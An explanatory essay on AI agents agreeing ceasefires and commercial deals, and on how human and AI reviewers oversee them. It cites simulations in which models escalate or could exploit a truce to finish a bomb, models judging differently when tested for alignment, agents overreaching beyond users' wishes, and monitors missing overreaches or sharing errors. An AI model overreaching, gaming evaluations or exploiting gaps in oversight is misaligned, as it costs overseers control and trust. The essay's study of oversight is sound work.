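Suppose one army normally gets 20 lorries of ammunition a day through enemy fire, but gets 60 through during the pause. It gains 40 loads, while its well-supplied opponent gains almost nothing. The agents could ban military convoys, but a drone can't see what a covered lorry is carrying, and inspectors could hardly reach every road within 24 hours. Banning all lorries would also stop food and medicine.

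To confirm the truce, each government secretly sends its answer to the mediator. If both say yes, the mediator announces that the truce will continue. Otherwise, the mediator announces only that it has not been confirmed. Neither government then gains by waiting to see what the other does, as it could under exit penalties when one side had to decide first.

Secrecy also removes a reason to accept, since a government may say yes only to avoid public blame. A 24-hour pause may also be too short. Israel's cabinet approved the January deal more than two days after the mediators announced it, so a 24-hour pause from the announcement would have ended before the vote. Three days would have been enough, but the army with the ammunition lorries would gain 120 loads instead of 40.

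**Letting it lapse.** At 6 a.m. on Tuesday, if either answer is missing, the governments are free to fight again.

This is probably the most dangerous step, because each side knows when the other may attack and might do better to attack a minute earlier. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) offers some evidence from experiments in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played repeated games of conflict. Telling the models that the game had a fixed end made war more likely, and adding more powers raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. The four models differed widely in how prone to war they were to begin with, but these effects appeared in each of them.

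The governments could make the pause continue until one of them gives twelve hours' notice. That would remove the fixed end time for which either side could plan an attack, but a country whose ministers never met would stay in a truce that none of them had approved. The governments might prefer this to a war that resumes because a minister was ill, but an army that cannot supply its position for long would not.

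As with a trading program, shutting down the agent would not undo what it had already agreed to, so each government would still need a person who can contact the mediator and end the pause.

### What language models do in simulated crises

No government or armed group has publicly given an AI agent authority to agree to a ceasefire. The evidence on how such an agent might behave comes from games and simulations, where an agent that makes a bad agreement loses points.

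The models in *Age of LLM* (2026) rarely agreed to stop fighting. The benchmark pits two language models against each other in a strategy game with hidden information, where they can send messages, make offers and build a nuclear bomb. The models exchanged 1,804 free messages. They accepted 3 of 46 ceasefire proposals and 1 of 14 peace proposals. Their 59 ultimatums produced 3 victories.

The scoring discouraged peace, so this does not show that the models are warlike. A victory was worth 3 points, while peace ended the match in a draw worth 1 point to each side. If a defeat is worth nothing, a model should accept peace only when its estimated chance of winning is below one in three. In a match that somebody will win, the two models' chances add up to one, so they can't both be that low. If both estimates are accurate, at least one model should always refuse. Real wars destroy much of what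 the winner hoped to gain, so a government could reasonably value peace at more than a third of a victory.

The game's ceasefires banned conventional attacks for three turns, but either side could still launch a nuclear bomb at an extra cost. A model close to finishing its bomb could therefore use a ceasefire to protect itself until the bomb was ready. A real 24-hour pause could be exploited in the same way if its text left out some kinds of attack, such as cyberattacks.

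Models have also negotiated against people. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players make private promises, which they are free to break, and then reveal their moves at the same time. Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people in 2022 and finished in the top tenth of those who had played more than once. Cicero bargained well, but players in Diplomacy control all of their own armies, so it never had to persuade a cabinet or a commander to honour what it had promised.

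Other experiments test what models do with military power. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models each run eight fictional countries for fourteen simulated days, and all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted this kind of design to future conflict zones, with actions suited to modern warfare, and scored the models' decisions for legal risk and moral harm. An agent that can agree a truce and also command forces would need both kinds of test. A government could avoid much of the military risk by giving its negotiating agent no control over weapons.

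The language of the talks may matter too. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) ran the same simulated diplomatic crisis in English and in Turkish, with six models in fixed roles. The experiment disguised real conflicts to keep the models from recalling how they had ended. Its records would suit a later review because the software checked each briefing against a hash, logged the check with every event, and stored the models' private reasoning without showing it to the other players.

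Trials like these may still mislead a government about how its agent will behave in a war. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) gives one reason in its title. If a model's judgments shift when its values are being tested, a reassuring result might not carry over to real talks. A government could check for such a shift by mixing simulated offers with real ones, though the mediator would have to know which were which.

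### What the United States and China said in Shenzhen

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In the same interview he also described it as an agreement that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved.

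The first version would require a person to take part in agreeing to a ceasefire, because that is a military decision. The second would not obviously require this, because holding fire does not launch an operation, but it might require a person to decide whether to resume a major attack when a pause lapses.

China's official account is less specific. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It does not mention a military pledge, and no joint written text recorded one. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

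An unwritten promise between presidents can carry legal weight. The Vienna Convention covers only written treaties but leaves the force of oral agreements open, and a head of state needs no full powers to speak for the state. But it is hard to prove what the presidents promised. The Chinese and US governments had been more precise about their plans after their previous summit in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and adds that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

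Without a text that defines "involved," the word could mean very little. If an agent agreed to a pause at 2 a.m. and a duty officer pressed a button at 2:01 without reading the terms, either government could say a human had been involved.

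## Human reviewers who cannot read everything

A duty officer with one truce to approve has time to read it, but if a company's agents close a thousand deals a day, its staff may not have time to read them all before the right to cancel expires. Anthropic's study of its own workforce gives an idea of how quickly agents can come to produce more than their reviewers can check.

### Six hours of agent work for each hour of staff time

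Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, Anthropic's agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. They counted only interactive sessions, which an employee starts and directs. They added up the hours of agents working in parallel and left out waits of more than 30 minutes. They calculated employee hours by multiplying headcount by a 40-hour week. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the research departments alone.

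*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists, by department, how long it would take to read a week of agents' output. The estimates convert the output into words and assume that people read 250 words a minute. Someone in marketing would need 12 hours, someone in legal or policy 26, and someone in finance 43, which is more than the working week. An engineer or researcher would need 424 hours, more than the 168 hours in a full week.

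Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for people. "Meta-work", such as planning and monitoring what agents do, grew from 10% to 22% of sessions. Hochstein quotes an engineer who complained that agents ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger.

A study of one AI company can show that reviewers cannot read everything when a firm pushes agents into nearly all its work, but not how common this is elsewhere. Anthropic sells the agents and has not published the raw data. The study found that staff processed more contracts and closed more sales, but its reading times cover everything the agents wrote. Those times could overstate or understate how long it takes to review an agreement. A reviewer can check a purchase order without reading the agent's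 drafts, but comparing a contract with stock records takes longer than reading ordinary prose.

The study also compared code that agents wrote with code that the same people wrote themselves in the same month and the same part of the system. Somewhat reassuringly, it found no difference in how much of the code staff later deleted or reversed. But staff can reverse only the mistakes they find, and they can reverse code months later, whereas the right to cancel a purchase may expire within hours.

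### How often people say yes

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked users for permission before running most commands. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high approval rate alone proves little, because most commands are harmless and should be approved.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used the result to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check. The testers had no project of their own to lose, but a clerk who approves purchases for other departments may have no more at stake.

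The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. People may read a plan more carefully because it comes less often, though plans may also need more changes. A company could try asking a manager to approve the night's purchasing plan instead of each of 300 orders.

Setting rules in advance might also spare people the questions. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another had a model review the actions, and the third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

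The group with rules did worst. About 60% of the excessive actions went through, compared with about 40% when people approved each action and 46% with the model. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent acted. They then approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. The rules cut the number of questions from 18 to about 11, but writing the rules took up most of the time saved.

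People are better at catching faults when something visibly goes wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes faulty. Participants readily noticed faults that made a test fail, but often missed faults that passed the tests, while remaining highly confident. An order for 40,000 batteries from the usual supplier at the usual price is this second kind of fault unless something on the screen draws attention to the quantity.

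### 711 warnings in one window

Drawing attention to a fault doesn't always work either. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index, creating an order worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes what happened next.

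The trading software listed 711 warnings in a window that could show only 18 at a time, and the trader overrode them without scrolling down to read the rest. Hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, removed $248 billion of the order. Another window then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The trader had checked the size of the order in a field that should have shown its value. But the field's data feed was down, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by −1 instead of by the index price of $7,684.40. It displayed −58,000,000, which was the figure the trader expected to see.

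Over the next 14 minutes an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares, until the trader noticed the wrong position in another system and cancelled the rest. Citigroup lost $48 million. Two UK regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million, according to the Bank of England.

The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on any of 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A third team's software filtered out all but eight of those alerts. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

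No AI agent was involved, and a purchasing company could design a better window than Citigroup's. A single line comparing the order with the desk's usual ones would have been harder to miss than 711 warnings. A clearer display still might not have been enough, because the trader also clicked past a window that showed $196 billion. A hard limit on the whole order would have been enough. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but nobody had added it in London.

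### A thousand deals at six minutes each

Suppose a company's agents close 1,000 deals a day and a person needs six minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes 100 hours, a full day's work for about 13 people. If the company can't spare 13 people, it can check a random sample.

Suppose also that each deal has a 1% chance of being bad, which means about ten bad deals a day. The chance that a sample of *n* deals contains no bad ones is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>.

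| Deals read | Time | Chance of finding at least one bad deal | Bad deals found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 hours | 40% | 0.5 |
| 300 | 30 hours | 95% | 3 |
| 950 | 95 hours | Over 99.9% | 9.5 |

A sample of 300 deals works well as an audit of the agent. If it contains no bad deals, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all its deals are bad. If it contains one, staff can look for the cause in the agent's log, and fixing that cause may prevent many similar mistakes. Reading 50 deals a day for six days gives the same confidence, provided the agent stays the same.

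The same sample leaves about seven of the day's ten bad deals in force. If one of the ten is the order for 40,000 batteries, there is a 30% chance that anyone reads it. To have a 95% chance of catching that order, the company would have to read 95% of its deals. Spreading the work over six days doesn't help here, because the right to cancel Monday's orders will probably have expired by Saturday.

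All this assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad deal. A reviewer who noticed only 13.6% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command, would find at least one in a sample of 300 only about a third of the time. Reviewers who spend six minutes on an order should do better than testers who glanced at a command, but a company needs to measure how many bad deals its reviewers catch.

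*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. If the company slips 20 fake bad deals into a month's reviews and the reviewer finds 12, the reviewer catches about 60% of bad deals. Finding three real bad deals in a sample of 300 would then suggest that the sample contained about five. The company has to make sure the fake orders never reach a supplier. The paper also recommends rotating people between tasks to prevent fatigue, and not letting anyone who benefits from a deal approve it.

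### Choosing which deals to read

A reviewer with five hours can do much better than reading 50 deals at random. If 40 of the thousand deals are worth more than $10,000, reading all 40 takes four hours. But an agent that overpays by $5 on each of the other 960 loses $4,800 a day, or $1.2 million over 250 working days, and a reviewer who reads only the large deals won't see the loss. The fifth hour is best spent reading ten of the small deals, chosen at random.

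Reversibility matters as well as value. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code's automatic check sorts actions partly by reversibility. The agent may edit files within a project without a check because the user can review and undo the changes. Most commands that reach outside the project go to the reviewing model. Purchases are harder to sort because they become less reversible over time. Reviewers should see an order that ships at ten before a larger one that the company can cancel until Thursday, and the list needs re-sorting as deadlines approach.

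Software can also flag deals that differ from past ones, which would catch the deal for 40,000 batteries immediately. Suppose it flags nine of the ten bad deals and, by mistake, 5% of the 990 good ones. The reviewer then spends six hours checking about 59 deals and finds nine bad ones. A random sample of 59 would contain 0.6 bad deals on average.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. For a company whose agents make a thousand deals a day, each taking six minutes to review, the first system would require almost ten more hours of review a day. Presumably the second system's mistakes were easier to pick out in advance. A company comparing agents on accuracy alone would not notice this difference.

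A gradual change can get past this kind of filter. If an agent pays 1% more for batteries each week, every order looks like the last one, but after a year the price has risen from $2 to $3.36. Comparing each order with a fixed baseline or an outside price would reveal this.

People also loosen filters that annoy them. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share if its price had moved 5% since the order arrived. Staff raised the limit to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the mistaken trade two years later.

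A very sensitive filter sends reviewers more deals, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more decisions to a tiring reviewer can make a system less safe. Suppose the 50 most suspicious deals include eight of the ten bad ones, and the top 300 include all ten. A reviewer who catches 90% of the bad deals on the short list but only 30% on the long one would find about seven on the short list and three on the long one. The paper's results come from modelling, not from watching people, though Anthropic's testers did get worse as their sessions went on. A hostile supplier could exploit this fatigue by sending many odd but harmless offers before the harmful one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind's work on traps for agents anticipates attacks designed to tire out reviewers.

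The company might decide to let small deals become final without review. If 700 of the thousand are worth less than $200, about seven of them will be bad. At an average loss of $50 each, these cost $350 a day. Reading all 700 takes 70 hours, which at $40 an hour costs $2,800. Suppliers would also prefer that small deals skip review, because they could ship those orders immediately.

The calculation changes if a supplier learns the threshold, because adding $20 to each of the 700 orders would cost the company $14,000 a day without any of them attracting attention. If the company keeps paying, the supplier might also come to believe that the agent has authority to accept such prices, much as Francis Azur's bank relied on years of paid credit card bills. Capping the unread total for each supplier would limit the loss, and reading a small random sample of orders would probably reveal the pattern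 within days.

### When the reviewer is another model

An AI reviewer can read all thousand deals without getting tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline over a session. It did worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, missing 17%.

The check starts with a fast filter, which wrongly stops 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage reconsiders everything the filter stops, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises the share of real overreaches that get through from 6.6% to 17%. If the same rates applied to purchases, which nobody has tested, the filter alone would flag about 84 good deals and about nine of the ten bad ones, which would take a person a little over nine hours to read. With both stages, a person would have only about a dozen deals to read, but one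 or two bad ones would get through, instead of fewer than one on average. A company with a reviewer to spare might do better to send that person everything the filter flags.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A reviewer of the battery order might make the same mistake by noticing the quantity but treating a manager's message, "make sure we don't run out", as permission for it.

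A reviewing model may also make the same mistakes as the agent that negotiated the deal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly in one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Neither study involved negotiation, but both suggest that using another company's model as the reviewer won't make the review fully independent.

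The number of bad deals that get past two reviewers depends on how often both miss the same ones. If the negotiating agent makes ten bad deals a day and the first reviewer misses 17% of them, about 1.7 get through. A second reviewer with the same miss rate would reduce this to about 0.3 if its errors were unrelated to the first one's, but would not reduce it at all if it made exactly the same errors.

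People and models can also find the same cases difficult. Anthropic's figures imply that its automatic check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and that the testers refused only six of those 116 (5%), compared with 15% of the commands the check blocked. The missed commands may have looked less dangerous. Stopping every command that either the tester refused or the check blocked would have stopped 943, only six more than the check alone.

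Even a reviewer with entirely different weaknesses will approve the battery order if it relies on the same misread spreadsheet. Anthropic reduces this dependence by showing the reviewing model only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations or search results. The model did worse on the test of overreaches when Anthropic included that hidden material. But without it, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found a figure or made it up. A company could get around this by having the reviewer look up the stock level in the original records.

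### A second AI that approved 56% of agreements

MIT IDE's *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* (2026) describes NegotiateAI, a marketplace that puts an AI reviewer between the negotiating agents and a person. MIT students built it for farmers and food buyers on iTradeNetwork's platform. Agents bargain over produce such as strawberries, and another AI, the Orchestrator, decides which completed agreements to put forward. In 182,812 simulations, the agents reached agreement more than 90% of the time, and the Orchestrator approved 56% of the agreements.

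The Orchestrator decides whether to approve each agreement by estimating its worth and comparing it with what the company's other open negotiations might produce. This is not human ratification, and its main purpose is not to find mistakes. The Orchestrator may hold back a good deal because a better one seems likely. It could also approve 40,000 units of something the company doesn't need, if the price is excellent and its estimate relies on the same wrong stock figure.

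The design therefore sends each approved deal to a human supervisor, who can accept, change or reject it. The supervisor sees the terms, the negotiation history and the Orchestrator's reasoning. Given what Anthropic found about its own reviewer, the supervisor should perhaps see the reasoning only after forming a view. If the company removed human review to save time, the Orchestrator's approvals would bind the company to deals that no person there had considered.

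Matching, negotiating and passing a deal to the supervisor takes 22 seconds, not counting the supervisor's reading time. Reading time hardly matters for a few deals a day, since the phone calls that the system replaces take days. But if the agents complete a thousand agreements and the Orchestrator approves 560, a single supervisor who spends six minutes on each approved deal needs 56 hours. A strawberry deal at the end of the queue would wait seven working days, and strawberries keep for only two to three weeks.
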